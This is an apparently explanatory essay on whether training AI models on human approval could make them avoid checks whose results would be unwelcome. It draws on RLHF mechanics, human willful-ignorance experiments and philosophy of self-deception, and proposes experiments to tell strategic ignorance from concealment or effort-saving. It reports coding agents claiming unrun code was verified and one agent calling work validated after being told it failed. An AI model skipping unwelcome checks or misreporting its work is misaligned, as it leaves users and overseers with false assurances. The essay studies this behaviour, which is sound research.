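# Strategic ignorance as a possible product of training AI systems on human approval

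## What would it mean for an AI system to be strategically ignorant?

Strategic ignorance means not knowing something because not knowing brings a benefit. Economists and psychologists use the term for people who avoid information that would hurt them or create an obligation they do not want. Tafveez (2026), in *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, asks whether language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, do something similar. One reason to suspect they do is that companies train these models partly on whether people like their answers, and people often prefer answers without bad news.

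Suppose a developer asks a coding assistant whether a new release is safe to ship. The assistant is a language model that can open files and run commands on the developer's machine. The project has a test for its payment code, and the test may fail. The assistant reads through the changes, doesn't run the test, and answers that the release looks fine. The developer likes the answer and ships the release.

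The answer may even be true, and the assistant had seen no result that contradicted it. But it skipped an available inspection, meaning a step that could reveal an unwelcome finding. An unwelcome finding is a fact that would make the pleasing answer false or harder to give.

Coding agents sometimes behave this way. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, compares each builder's final report with the log of what the builder did. Six of the reports on newly created agents contradicted the logs. In four of those six, the builder said that code worked or had been verified, but the final version of that code, or of the relevant path through it, had never been run.

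Such reports look fairly rare, though. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) counted 13 unsupported claims of verification in the initial phase of 510 runs in one arm of its experiment, and 22 when resumed work was included. An AI assistant labelled the claims, without independent human annotators. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied ten command-line agents on one benchmark and one software scaffold. Once an agent had a complete solution, it checked it in 99.53% of runs, but the checks caught only 61.43% of the wrong solutions. An assistant that runs no test at all is therefore the crude version of the example. A subtler one runs the easy test and skips the hard one, but detection rates alone cannot distinguish it from an agent that could not think of a better test.

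### How approval training works

Approval training here means any training that rewards a model for outputs that people, or a model of their judgements, rate highly. The standard form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI used RLHF to turn GPT-3, which could only continue text, into an assistant called InstructGPT.

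About 40 contractors first wrote examples of good answers, and GPT-3 was trained to imitate them. The model then produced four to nine answers to each prompt, and a contractor ranked them from best to worst. Each ranking yielded between six pairwise comparisons (for four answers) and 36 (for nine).

The comparisons went into a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns a single number $r(x,y)$. Ouyang and colleagues fitted it so that the gap between two scores predicts which response a person would choose:

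$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

A one-point lead corresponds to a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a two-point lead to an 88% chance. In a check with separately trained reward models, predictions were correct only about 72% of the time for contractors whose rankings were used in training and about 70% for others. But even the contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

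The last stage adjusts the policy, which is the model under training seen as a rule that gives each possible response a probability. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. Left alone, this process can drift into odd text that happens to score well, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting point. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) writes the total reward as

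$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{PM}} - \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(\text{policy} \parallel \text{policy}_0)$$

where $r_{\text{PM}}$ is the reward model's score, $D_{\text{KL}}$ (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from those of the original, and $\lambda$ sets how much that movement costs. In practice developers rarely run the sequence once. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an ongoing process in which they keep updating the preference data and the reward models.

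The reward in these formulas depends on the prompt and the response, so what the model knew, or could have found out, affects the score only as far as it shows in the text the rater sees. Ouyang and colleagues had a related difficulty measuring honesty. They would have had to compare the model's output with its "belief" about the right answer, which they couldn't observe, so they measured whether its statements were true instead.

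By that measure, their training helped. On tasks where an answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. People mostly prefer correct answers, so training on approval often rewards accuracy. The worry is limited to cases where raters like the accurate answer less and cannot tell that the answer they prefer leaves something out.

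Developers now mix approval with other rewards. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists two besides RLHF. Automatically checked rewards are mostly for mathematics and code, where a program can compare the result with a known solution. With rubrics, a language model acting as judge scores a response against explicit criteria. AI judges make feedback cheap but may pass on their own biases, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes. Training still uses human preferences too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a model released in July 2026, mentions paid workers who do "preference selection", and Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for the model includes preference data from reinforcement learning.

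The mixture matters in the release example because a reward based on running the payment test would penalize a reassuring answer whenever the test failed. A judge that reads only the assistant's closing message has no more information than the developer.

### Three ways of not knowing

In the release example, the assistant fails to *acquire* a fact, since the test result doesn't exist until somebody runs the test. Tafveez's benchmark isolates this kind of failure. A model in charge of deploying a system, such as a fraud detector, first chooses between inspecting the safety evidence and deploying at once. It can see the finding and respond to it only if it inspects. Most safety evaluations show the model the bad news at the start and measure how it responds, so a model could do well on them and still, in Tafveez's phrase, "fail by never looking". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude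 Opus 4.8, an earlier model, labels a closely related failure "Cheap verification skipped" and applies that label to two of five example shortcomings relative to human researchers.

A model can also know a fact and fail to *consult* it. Suppose the assistant opened the payment library's changelog an hour earlier, and the changelog recorded the removal of a function that the release still calls. Or suppose the assistant learned about the removal during training. Either way, it doesn't bring up the fact at any step of its reasoning before it answers. If the developer then asked directly, in the same session, whether the library still has that function, the assistant would answer correctly, which distinguishes this case from the next.

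Sometimes a model lacks knowledge because training never formed it. Suppose the raters who scored an assistant's code reviews liked reassuring reviews equally well whether or not the code contained a race condition (a fault in which two processes interfere by touching the same data at once). Their scores would not train the model to recognize race conditions, and no later question could draw out knowledge it never formed. Most gaps in a model's knowledge have more ordinary causes. For example, Anthropic tests Opus 5 with a command-line tool that did not appear in its training, and the model should read the documentation before guessing at a command. It doesn't know the tool because the training data happened not to include it, and whether it then reads the documentation is a question of acquiring knowledge. Approval training also comes after a long phase of text prediction that supplies most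 of what a model knows, so it probably has less opportunity to produce this form of ignorance than the others.

Each form calls for different evidence. A log of commands shows whether the assistant ran the test, but not whether it drew on a file it had already read. For that, researchers need to estimate the model's internal belief, which is the probability it assigns to a claim. They base the estimate on its answer probabilities or the activity inside the network, not on what it tells the user.

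### Lying, sycophancy, hallucination and incapacity

An assistant has to know a result to lie about it. If it runs the payment test, sees it fail and still answers that the release looks fine, it is concealing the failure, which tests for lying are designed to catch. One such test, MASK, measures whether a model under pressure contradicts the belief it states when asked plainly. An assistant with no belief about the payment test would pass because it has no belief to contradict.

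Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy, as when a developer writes "I'm sure this one is solid" and the assistant goes along. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, define it as agreement with a false view that the prompt conveys. The developer in the release example asked a question without conveying a view, so the example does not fit that definition. Strategic ignorance concerns what the assistant did or didn't do before answering. It can make sycophancy easier, since an assistant that has not run the test has less reason to disagree.

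An assistant that says the payment test passed when no test ran is hallucinating, whereas a strategically ignorant one can say "looks fine" without inventing a result. Hallucination and strategic ignorance can occur together, as with the assurances in the *AgentSWE* reports about code that had never run.

An assistant's ignorance is due to incapacity if it lacks permission to run the test or cannot interpret the output. It would be just as ignorant even if a failing result were welcome.

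Some real cases are hard to classify. In one of the two remaining *AgentSWE* reports, an agent running on the model Qwen3.6 said the web-research agent it had built was complete and validated, with every citation resolving. One round earlier, a judge had told it that no citations matched. The agent had received the unwelcome finding, so this was not a failure to acquire information. It may have concealed the feedback or never consulted it, and the log is consistent with both explanations.

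The hardest rival explanation to rule out is that the assistant is saving effort. Tests take time, and an assistant may skip slow ones regardless of what they would reveal. Its ignorance is strategic in the relevant sense only if the benefit comes from not having the result. An assistant shows this pattern if it skips the payment test when a failure would spoil the answer but runs an equally slow test when a failure would be harmless, rather than skipping both to save effort.

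### The hypothesis

The hypothesis is that training on human approval makes a model less likely to acquire, consult or form knowledge that would be unwelcome, because responses produced without that knowledge earned more approval. Neither the developer nor the model needs to have planned this. The hypothesis rests on two claims, and either could be false even if the other is true.

One claim is that not knowing raises approval. For this to be true, the responses a policy writes in training without checking for problems must score higher on average than those it writes after checking. Raters must either be unable to see that the policy skipped the check or not mind that it did. The policy must also tend to report what it finds, because an assistant that ran a test and hid the failure would get the same approval as one that never ran it. But raters may value evidence. A developer might well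 prefer "I ran the payment test and it passed" to "looks fine", in which case checking raises approval whenever the test is likely to pass. Not knowing could therefore raise approval when a test often fails but lower it when the test nearly always passes.

The other claim is that training responds to the difference. For that to happen, a score given to the whole response must change the probability of an earlier choice, whether to run a command. Shapira and colleagues prove a result of this kind for sycophancy, showing that optimisation makes a behaviour more common when it is over-represented among the starting model's high-scoring responses. The behaviour hardly changes if the starting model almost always does the same thing, because the reward has little variation to act on. If inspection works the same way, the near-universal checking that Luo and colleagues observed means that approval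 training would have few unchecked runs to reward. There would be much more variation to act on in which check the model runs and how demanding that check is.

A direct test would train two copies of one model, the first on approval and the second on a reward that doesn't depend on how welcome an answer is, and then count how often each copy runs the test that may fail. No such experiment appears to have been published. Benchmarks like Tafveez's record the decisions and stated reasons of finished models, whose training mixed many rewards. A low rate of inspection in these benchmarks would be consistent with the hypothesis, but it could not show that training on approval was the cause.

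## Why do people sometimes choose not to know?

Experimenters can observe people choosing not to know in a variant of the dictator game, played for a few dollars. In the standard game, one player, the decider, divides money with another player who has no say. Deciders often give some of it away, which many economists had taken as a sign that people care about fair outcomes. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) questioned that interpretation in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, using a version in which deciders could avoid finding out how their choice affected the other player.

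### Six dollars or five

In the baseline version, the decider sees both players' payoffs. Option A pays the decider $6 and the other player $1, while option B pays each of them $5. 74% of deciders chose B, which cost them $1 and gave the other player $4 more.

In the hidden-information version, deciders saw only their own payoffs, which were still $6 for A and $5 for B. The other player's payoffs either matched the baseline or were the other way round, with equal probability:

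| Option | Decider gets | Other player gets if interests conflict | Other player gets if interests align |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $6 | $1 | $5 |
| B | $5 | $5 | $1 |

The decider could click a button to see which column applied. Clicking was free, and the decider could still pick either option afterwards. So anyone who had chosen B in the baseline because they wanted a fair result could click and choose B again if the interests conflicted.

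*Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025), a review of the research that followed, reports that 44% of deciders never clicked. When interests conflicted, 37% of deciders chose B, half the baseline rate. Every decider who didn't click in those games took the $6. Among those who clicked, 75% chose B, almost exactly the baseline rate.

Once a decider has skipped the button, taking the $6 is hard to criticize. The other player gets $3 on average under either option, so choosing B costs the decider a dollar without helping the other player on average. Any fault lies in the earlier decision not to click, since clicking was free and would have shown whether giving up the dollar would help the other player. Dana and colleagues concluded that many people are fair in the baseline mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, either to themselves or to others. They use the term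 "moral wiggle room" for uncertainty that lets a person act selfishly without seeming selfish.

### Replications

Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, pointed out that clicking the button to reveal the other player's payoffs takes a little effort and delays payment. People also tend to judge harmful actions more harshly than equally harmful inactions (omission bias), and in the original design a decider stayed ignorant by doing nothing. Larson and Capra therefore replaced the button with two paper folders, one for revealing the payoffs and one for not revealing them, and the decider had to open one of them. They also ran the experiment double-blind, so that even the experimenters didn't know who had chosen what.

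The pattern persisted, with 53% of deciders opening the folder that kept them ignorant. The table compares how often deciders chose the fair option, B, when interests conflicted.

| Deciders | Dana and colleagues | Larson and Capra |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 74% | 78% |
| Hidden information, everyone | 37% | 22% |
| Hidden information, those who looked | 75% | 40% |
| Hidden information, those who did not look | 0% | 0% |

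The replication was small, though. Larson and Capra recruited 54 students, so 27 were deciders, and the reported percentages are consistent with nine deciders in each of the two groups they compared. Their reported p-value of 0.028 for the difference matches a one-sided test on those counts. A two-sided test gives about 0.057, so the experiment is weak evidence on its own.

The later paper *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) pooled 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants. About 40% of participants avoided information that they could easily have had. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when participants could avoid the information than when experimenters provided it. In a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Linh Vu puts the rates at 39% and 55%, respectively. The original experiment's rate of ignorance was therefore typical,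 but its 37-point drop in fairness was unusually large.

The share of participants who stayed ignorant varied widely, from 16% to 73% across the 14 studies for which Grossman and Hua obtained figures. Lind, Nyborg and Pauls (2019) kept close to the original design, yet 78% of their deciders looked, and selfish choices were not significantly more common than in the baseline. Other researchers have found no effect in some games about donations or trust. All the studies in the meta-analysis came from Western, rich, industrialized democracies, according to ACSH's *Willful Ignorance*, but Grossman and Hua cite separate cross-cultural evidence that the behaviour occurs elsewhere.

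Small changes in presentation can matter as much as the stakes. *I Didn't Know Either* (Hua, 2025) describes two versions of the game from one earlier study. About 70% of deciders stayed ignorant in the version closest to the original, but only about 30% did when they had to first decide whether to look and then choose an option. However, Grossman and Hua also report that splitting the two decisions across separate screens made almost no difference in an earlier pair of experiments, and they don't have a good explanation for the discrepancy.

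People are also influenced by how often others avoid information. Hua told some deciders that 10% of earlier participants had avoided the information, and told others 30% or 70%. Deciders looked more often when they heard that most people look. Those who had expected widespread ignorance changed their behaviour only when the figure was very different from what they had expected. Hua found no evidence that people inflate their estimates of others' ignorance to excuse their own.

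### Excuses, indifference and inattention

Someone who doesn't click may want an excuse for taking the $6, or may be bored, confused or uninterested in the other player. Vu and colleagues tried to separate excuse-seeking from distraction by comparing people who had asked for the information before choosing with people who received it without asking. If distraction or confusion were the only reason for not looking, the people who looked would be a random sample of participants, and the two groups would be equally altruistic. But according to the SPSP summary, people who had asked were 7 percentage points more likely to choose altruistically, so less altruistic people had evidently been more inclined to stay ignorant.

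The same averages allow a rough estimate of who the ignorant were. If 55% of people are altruistic when experimenters inform them, then about 62% of those who chose to look were altruistic. The lookers made up 60% of participants. Had everyone received the information, 55% of all participants should have been altruistic, and the ignorant 40% must account for whatever the lookers do not supply:

$$\frac{0.55 - 0.60 \times 0.62}{0.40} \approx 0.45$$

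This estimate suggests that nearly half of the people who stayed ignorant would have been altruistic if they had known, while the rest would have taken the $6 anyway. The figure is only a guide, because pooled averages need not fit together exactly.

The comparison shows that distraction cannot be the whole explanation, but it doesn't quite establish Vu's inference that some participants stayed ignorant at least partly because they wanted an excuse. A decider who cares only about money has no use for the other player's payoffs and may skip the button out of indifference. If such people rarely click, and some fair-minded people miss the button because they aren't paying attention, then those who click would be more altruistic than average and altruism would fall overall, without anybody wanting an excuse. Grossman and Hua think that inattention, limited working memory and short-sighted reasoning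 may account for a sizeable part of the ignorance in these experiments. Time pressure also makes ignorance more common, which is compatible with either explanation.

The more persuasive evidence comes from situations in which indifferent or lazy people would behave differently from people who want an excuse. The British Psychological Society's digest of the meta-analysis reports that 20% to 40% of participants in some studies said they would pay to remain ignorant of harm to others, whereas an indifferent person would keep the money. Grossman and Hua add that some studies found ignorance even when it cost participants something. Deciders also look more often when the fair option costs them less, although looking takes the same effort.

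When ignorance would not excuse a selfish choice, people also readily click to find out. The release example needs this kind of comparison to rule out saved effort as the explanation. The comparison is the best reason to call some human ignorance strategic, but it doesn't show how much of it is.

Whether people stay ignorant depends partly on the default. Grossman (2014) compared three versions of the game. In the first, a decider who did nothing stayed ignorant. In the second, the decider had to choose between looking and not looking. In the third, the decider saw the information unless they took a step to avoid it. The share of deciders who stayed ignorant fell sharply from each version to the next.

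Perhaps most people just accept the default, which would point to inattention. Grossman and Hua prefer a different reading, in which ignorance works as an excuse, but a much weaker one if a person has to ask for it. Failing to press a button is easier to excuse than pressing one to keep the facts off the screen. Both mechanisms could be at work, and the default effect alone does not show how much each contributes. The folders in Larson and Capra's experiment show that some people will actively choose ignorance, but the experiment had too few deciders to establish how common this is.

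### Self-image as a reason not to look

Most of these experiments are anonymous, so it isn't obvious whom the excuse is for. In *Self-Image and Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, Grossman and van der Weele (2017) propose that it is for the person deciding. They use a signalling model, in which one party cannot see another's character and has to infer it from behaviour. Here, both parties are the same person. People are unsure how generous they are, care about the answer, and revise their opinion of themselves based on what they do.

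Taking the $6 while knowing that it costs the other player $4 is strong evidence of selfishness, but taking it without looking is weaker, because the decider can still believe they would have chosen B if they had known.

A simplified version with the experiment's payoffs shows how this can make ignorance attractive. Suppose that a decider's satisfaction is

$$U = \text{own payoff} + m\,q$$

where $q$ is the probability that the decider assigns to being a generous person after seeing what they did, and $m$ is what certainty on that point would be worth in dollars. Let $m = 2$. Let $q$ be 0.9 after a fair act, 0.1 after knowingly taking the $6 at the other player's expense, and 0.7 after taking it without looking. (These numbers are invented for the illustration.)

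In the baseline, option B is worth $5 + 1.8 = 6.8$ and option A is worth $6 + 0.2 = 6.2$, so this person chooses B, the fair option. When the information is hidden, looking and then acting fairly earns \$6 half the time and \$5 the other half, so it is worth $5.5 + 1.8 = 7.3$ on average. Looking and taking the \$6 regardless is worth $6 + 1.0 = 7.0$, because $q$ averages 0.5 over the two cases. Taking the \$6 without looking is worth $6 + 1.4 = 7.4$. This person therefore prefers not to find out, even though they would act fairly if they knew.

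The result depends on ignorance being a believable excuse. If only selfish people failed to look, anyone reasoning correctly would treat not looking as a sign of selfishness, and $q$ after ignorance would fall. In the example, looking and acting fairly becomes the better plan once $q$ after ignorance drops below 0.65. People who overlook the button by accident help keep it higher, so inattention can make the excuse more believable, even though it is also a rival explanation for not looking.

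Researchers dispute whether self-image drives the behaviour. Larson and Capra's double-blind design supports this explanation, since no experimenter could connect a choice with a person. But the other player still received a particular sum of money. Of the deciders who looked at the payoffs and found that interests conflicted, 60% took the $6 anyway. Larson and Capra suggest that these people may have felt less guilty because the recipient could not be sure they had seen the payoffs. If so, they cared about another person's opinion, even though that person was anonymous. In earlier work, Grossman (2015) also gave self-image little or no role in such games.

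*Do I Really Want to Know?*, by Matthey and Regner (2011), starts instead from cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding two conflicting thoughts. People who think of themselves as fair but know they have just taken the larger share hold two such thoughts, and they can avoid the second by not looking. In this game, the prediction is hard to tell apart from the self-image model's.

### How observers treat willful ignorance

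People can also benefit from staying ignorant because others treat ignorance leniently. This matters for approval training because a rater's judgement has consequences for the AI system being judged. Bartling, Engl and Weber (2014) tested this possibility by adding a third party who saw what the decider had done and could punish them.

Two deciders took the larger payoff and left the other player with the bad outcome, but only one had looked first. Third parties punished the ignorant decider less, although they could see that this decider had passed up the information. They treated harm done in ignorance as less blameworthy than the same harm done knowingly, even when the ignorance was a choice.

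Bartling and colleagues also found that third parties punished deciders for not looking, even when the outcome turned out to be harmless. Refusing to look reduced the punishment for a bad outcome but did not eliminate it, and third parties punished deciders who refused to look more than those who looked and then chose fairly.

Related experiments also found leniency. Krupka and Weber (2013) found that outside observers rated a selfish choice as less inappropriate when the decider had ignored the information than when the decider had known it. Conrads and Irlenbusch (2013) used the ultimatum game, in which the recipient can reject an offer and leave both players with nothing, and found fewer rejections when the situation left moral wiggle room. Grossman and Hua caution that whether ignorance protects the decider probably depends on how observers assign responsibility. An observer who thinks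 the decider had a duty to look may not be lenient.

Raters often see less than the third parties in Bartling's experiment did, and a rater who reads only an AI's closing message cannot penalize it for skipping a test. If the rater can also see the command log, the experiment suggests that they would penalize a bad outcome somewhat less if the AI didn't know about it, but would also penalize the AI for not checking. It is unclear which effect would be larger for AI outputs, because the participants were judging people who had kept money for themselves.

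The analogy is also incomplete, because the third parties punished people for causing harm, not for reporting bad news. By their standards, an assistant that runs the payment test and reports that it failed has behaved well and should score highest. Training would therefore favour ignorance over reporting the failure only if raters, besides being lenient, also preferred the reassurance.

Some people seem to want reassurance. In a related experiment where deciders could choose an adviser, about 25% sought out advisers who suppressed the unwelcome information. An adviser who wanted those people's approval would have had reason to withhold it. But they were a minority, and the information was about harm to a stranger, whereas a developer whose own release will break has more reason to want the truth.

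### What could carry over to a trained model

Tafveez based SAFE, a benchmark for language models, on the design of this game. The equation for $U$ shows which part of the game can be transferred without assuming anything about a model's inner life.

Looking never reduces the money a person can get, because someone who clicks can still take the $6 whatever the screen shows. Looking can hurt only through the term $mq$, because the person may now think less of themselves for taking the $6. For the game to describe a trained model, something must replace $mq$ so that what the model learns by looking makes the previously attractive response worth less.

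Raters' scores could give an AI system a reason to avoid learning about a problem if reporting a failed payment test earns a lower score than saying that the release looks fine. The penalty for knowing comes from the reward, not from shame, and researchers can measure it by comparing the scores of the two answers.

The assistant's tendency to report what it finds plays the same role as the decider's self-image. Without that tendency, running the test would not reduce the approval it receives. A model can therefore benefit from avoidance only if it is honest enough for knowledge to be a burden. Human deciders show a similar pattern in the illustration, where the person who prefers not to look would have been fair in the baseline.

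Other features of the game are less like training. Participants read the rules, know that the information exists and can work out in advance what they might lose by learning it. Scores can change a policy's behaviour during training even if the policy represents none of this. Whether avoiding information in this way should be called "strategic" is a separate question. Participants also usually decide once or a few times, whereas training repeats similar choices over many examples.

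Explaining a language model's behavior by shame, guilt or self-image requires a separate argument. In Grossman and van der Weele's account, people are uncertain about their own character, care about it and treat their past acts as evidence of it. To apply this account to a language model, researchers would have to show that the model represents its own character in a comparable way and that protecting this representation changes what it inspects. A model might also reproduce human excuse-making because it learned from text written by people who make excuses, but that habit could exist before any approval training. In either case, skipping the payment test would not be evidence of shame, since indifference and inattention can produce much of the same pattern even in people.

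## Can ignorance be strategic if nobody intended it?

Avoiding a fact on purpose seems to require already knowing it. If the coding assistant skips the payment test because the test would fail, it must already know about the failure, so it isn't ignorant. If it has no idea what the test would show, it seems to have no reason to skip that test in particular.

Philosophers have discussed a version of this problem in people as self-deception, which is roughly believing something false, against the evidence, because one wants it to be true. Deceiving somebody else normally involves knowing the truth and intending to hide it. If self-deception works the same way, one person has to carry out a plan and also be fooled by it, and knowing about the plan should make it fail. Mele (1998), in *Real Self-Deception*, calls this the dynamic puzzle.

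Some philosophers hold that self-deception is intentional but separate the deceiver from the deceived. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006), an official destroys the records of a crime and plants false ones, knowing that she will probably forget doing so. A year later she sincerely believes the false version. Mele accepts that people can deceive themselves this way but thinks that such cases are unusual and that ordinary self-deception involves no plan.

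### Avoiding an answer without knowing it

People can avoid learning an answer if they know what the question is. Deciders in the dictator game knew both possible sets of payoffs and knew they could press a button to see which set applied. The assistant could likewise know that a payment test exists and sometimes fails, without knowing whether it would fail this time.

Lynch, in *Willful Ignorance and Self-Deception*, gives the example of Burke, who develops symptoms that could come from a harmless condition or from an incurable, mostly fatal one. He avoids the doctor because he would rather not know if he has the fatal disease. Lynch argues that willful ignorance requires this kind of suspicion, which falls short of belief. If Burke believed he had the disease, nobody would call him ignorant of it, and if he felt sure he was healthy, he would not be avoiding anything.

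Suspicion also makes avoidance selective, and a rough expectation is enough for this. Brown and Walasek note in *Models of Deliberate Ignorance in Individual Choice* that people must often have some idea whether news is likely to be good or bad before they decide whether to get it.

Often people don't choose to be ignorant. Mele describes a historian who hopes that Plato shared her philosophical position. She searches the texts for support, consults commentaries that she expects to agree with her, and misses fairly obvious evidence to the contrary. She searches and consults intentionally, but she never intends to miss anything, and she may think she is simply finding out what Plato believed. Lynch (2017), in *An Agentive Non-Intentionalist Theory of Self-Deception*, defends a general account on which people deceive themselves through intentional actions that they do not intend as self-deception.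 A coding assistant could similarly choose a quick test over a demanding one without aiming to stay ignorant.

Habits can produce avoidance with even less thought. In *The Zoo of Models of Deliberate Ignorance*, Trimmer, McElreath and colleagues give the example of people who back away from snakes behind glass. Their ancestors could find out which snakes were dangerous only by risking a bite, so it made sense to avoid them all. The aversion remains even though the glass lets a person safely learn about the snake by walking up to it.

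A selection process can also favour avoiding information even when no individual planned to avoid it. Trimmer and colleagues imagine an animal whose offspring differ in how often they accept freely available information, which spreads the family's risk if conditions change. An offspring that turns the information down looks deliberately ignorant to anyone testing it, although it never chose that tendency. The researchers compare the animal to a plant that produces some seeds with small pores, which respond less readily to rain and so germinate later, yet few people would call those seeds deliberately ignorant of the weather. They conclude that the boundary of "deliberate" may always be blurry in real biological systems.

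### Function or intention?

On the functional reading, a behaviour is strategic if it exists because of the benefit it brought. Ignorance is strategic in this sense only if not knowing brought a benefit and that benefit explains why avoiding the knowledge became or stayed common.

Each part of the definition rules out some kinds of ignorance. Trimmer and colleagues describe people who mix mostly with others like themselves and so never hear about a useful invention. Their choices keep them ignorant, but they don't benefit from it, so Trimmer and colleagues don't count their ignorance as deliberate. An assistant that lacks permission to run a test may benefit from its ignorance if the developer likes the reassuring answer. But it lacks permission for reasons unrelated to that benefit, so its ignorance isn't strategic either.

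Brown and Walasek explain that many economic models describe people *as if* they were maximizing some quantity, without any claim about what goes through their heads. A modeller of deliberate ignorance has to specify that quantity, which might be peace of mind, a consistent self-image or better decisions. The modeller has to infer it from people's behaviour, whereas developers who train an AI system on approval can observe the candidate quantity directly, because it is the reward.

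Mele's work only partly supports the functional reading, because his account does without intention but still relies on a desire. In his example, Sam's wife is having an affair, and Sam's wish that she be faithful biases how he treats the evidence. The functional reading doesn't need a present desire either, because it explains a behaviour by the benefit that behaviour earned in the past. Support for this further step comes from the examples of selection, which biologists can observe in ways that philosophers cannot observe motives.

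Lockie argues that motivated self-deception requires an unconscious with a kind of agency of its own, and that rival accounts explain only unmotivated errors unless they reintroduce such an unconscious. The philosopher Donald Davidson, whom Mele discusses, held that self-deceivers must be aware that the evidence goes against them, since otherwise they would have no reason to treat it unfairly. On either view, a system without beliefs or intentions can be biased, like a scale that reads two kilos light, but it cannot avoid the truth in the way self-deceivers do. Mele replies that a desire can make some evidence more vivid or memorable without any such awareness, but this is less helpful to someone who doubts that the system has desires.

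Lynch's analysis is a good reason to be careful with the word "willful". He calls it negligence when a doctor damages a premature baby's eyesight because he hasn't read the latest issue of his medical journal. The doctor is to blame for his ignorance, but he didn't want to be ignorant. Lynch also imagines Burke too depressed to care whether he is ill, and denies that this Burke is willfully ignorant. For Lynch, the word implies that someone had good grounds for suspicion, could have found out with reasonable effort, ought to have done so, and chose not to. It also carries blame, since people speak of willful cruelty but never of willful kindness.

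Suppose that approval training halved how often a model ran tests likely to disappoint the user and left its other testing unchanged. A supporter of the functional reading would call the result strategic ignorance. A critic could accept the measurements and agree that users were worse off, but call it a biased process instead. The supporter should accept that the result does not show that the model has suspicions, desires or guilt.

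Further evidence could bring them closer. Researchers might find that a stronger internal belief that a test would fail made the model more likely to skip it. A model that wanted the truth would tend to run the test more often as failure seemed more likely, at least until failure was nearly certain and the test had little left to reveal. Skipping of this kind would resemble the suspicion that Lynch requires, and a critic would then have to say what else a choice to stay ignorant involves.

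Until then "strategic" is the safer word, provided it explains something. Trimmer and colleagues recall Molière's joke about a doctor who says that opium makes people sleepy because of its "dormative properties". Calling a model's ignorance strategic would be just as empty if it only meant that the model didn't look and that somebody liked the answer. They suggest deriving predictions that nobody knew beforehand, and some do follow from the functional reading.

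### Five explanations and how to separate them

Mele reports an experiment by the psychologist Ziva Kunda that shows the kind of comparison required. Kunda had 75 women and 86 men read an article claiming that caffeine causes a serious breast disease in women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little. Among men, whom the article did not threaten, heavy consumers were slightly more convinced. In another study, where the reported danger was modest, the difference among women disappeared. A general habit of doubting articles about caffeine would not produce this pattern. Kunda studied how people judge evidence they have already read, but the same design can show whether a model avoids getting evidence.

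A model may fail to look because it cannot, because it is saving effort, because it already has the unwelcome finding and is concealing it, or because it is strategically ignorant. It may also be indifferent to truth, meaning that whether its answer is true does not affect what it does.

The table gives the prediction of each explanation when nothing else is going on.

| Explanation | Inspection becomes free | Likely finding becomes more unwelcome but no more important | Researchers supply the fact unasked | Same model after approval training, compared with before |
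|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incapacity | No change, unless cost was the obstacle | No change | Uses the fact if it can understand it | Inspection is rare both times |
| Saving effort | Inspects more | No change | Uses the fact | Any fall in inspection is similar for welcome and unwelcome findings |
| Indifference to truth | Little change | No change | Answer hardly depends on the fact, good or bad | Any fall in inspection is similar for welcome and unwelcome findings |
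| Concealment | Little change, since it has nothing to learn | Hides the finding more often | Hides the fact if it is unwelcome | Hides more, while its internal belief stays accurate |
| Strategic ignorance | Still avoids unwelcome findings | Inspects less | Uses the fact and reports it | Inspection falls mainly where findings are unwelcome |

Brown and Walasek, like Trimmer and colleagues, limit deliberate ignorance to information that is free or nearly free. Researchers could therefore start by running the payment test in advance and letting the assistant read the result with a single short command. If the assistant then reads the result every time, it was probably saving effort before. If it still doesn't, the snake example is a reason not to rule out effort. A model trained where tests were slow may have learned to skip them, and may keep skipping them even when the results are easy to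 check.

It is harder to make a finding more unwelcome without also making it more important. One developer could say she hopes to ship today, and another could say he would be glad of a reason to wait. The code, the chance of failure and the harm a failure would do to customers should be the same in both cases. If an assistant runs the test less often for the first developer, it is responding to how welcome the result would be, which saving effort alone cannot explain.

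Importance has to stay fixed because it can counteract the desire to avoid bad news. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Josh, who loves a brand of chocolate and hopes that exploited farmers did not produce it. Wrongly believing that they didn't would do him little harm, so he demands a lot of evidence before he believes that they did. If Josh worked for a fair-trade organization, he could hope for the same thing just as strongly but be more alert to evidence against it, because a mistake would damage his credibility. Similarly, a model might inspect more if a payment failure would bankrupt the company as well as disappoint the developer, and the higher stakes would mask any avoidance.

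Giving the model the missing test result helps distinguish strategic ignorance from concealment. A strategically ignorant model reports the failing test once it has the result, whereas a concealing model leaves it out. The result should arrive where the developer cannot see it, such as in a log that only the model reads, because the model would gain nothing by hiding a failure the developer had already seen. It also has to be prominent, because a model can fail to consult a fact in its context. To rule out that the model knew the result before it declined to look, researchers can decide at random whether the code contains a fault that only the test would expose.

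A model that is indifferent to truth may also give the pleasing answer after receiving bad news, which makes it look like a concealer. The two differ in how they respond to good news. A concealer reports a passing test result and suppresses a failing one, while an indifferent model gives nearly the same answer whatever the result.

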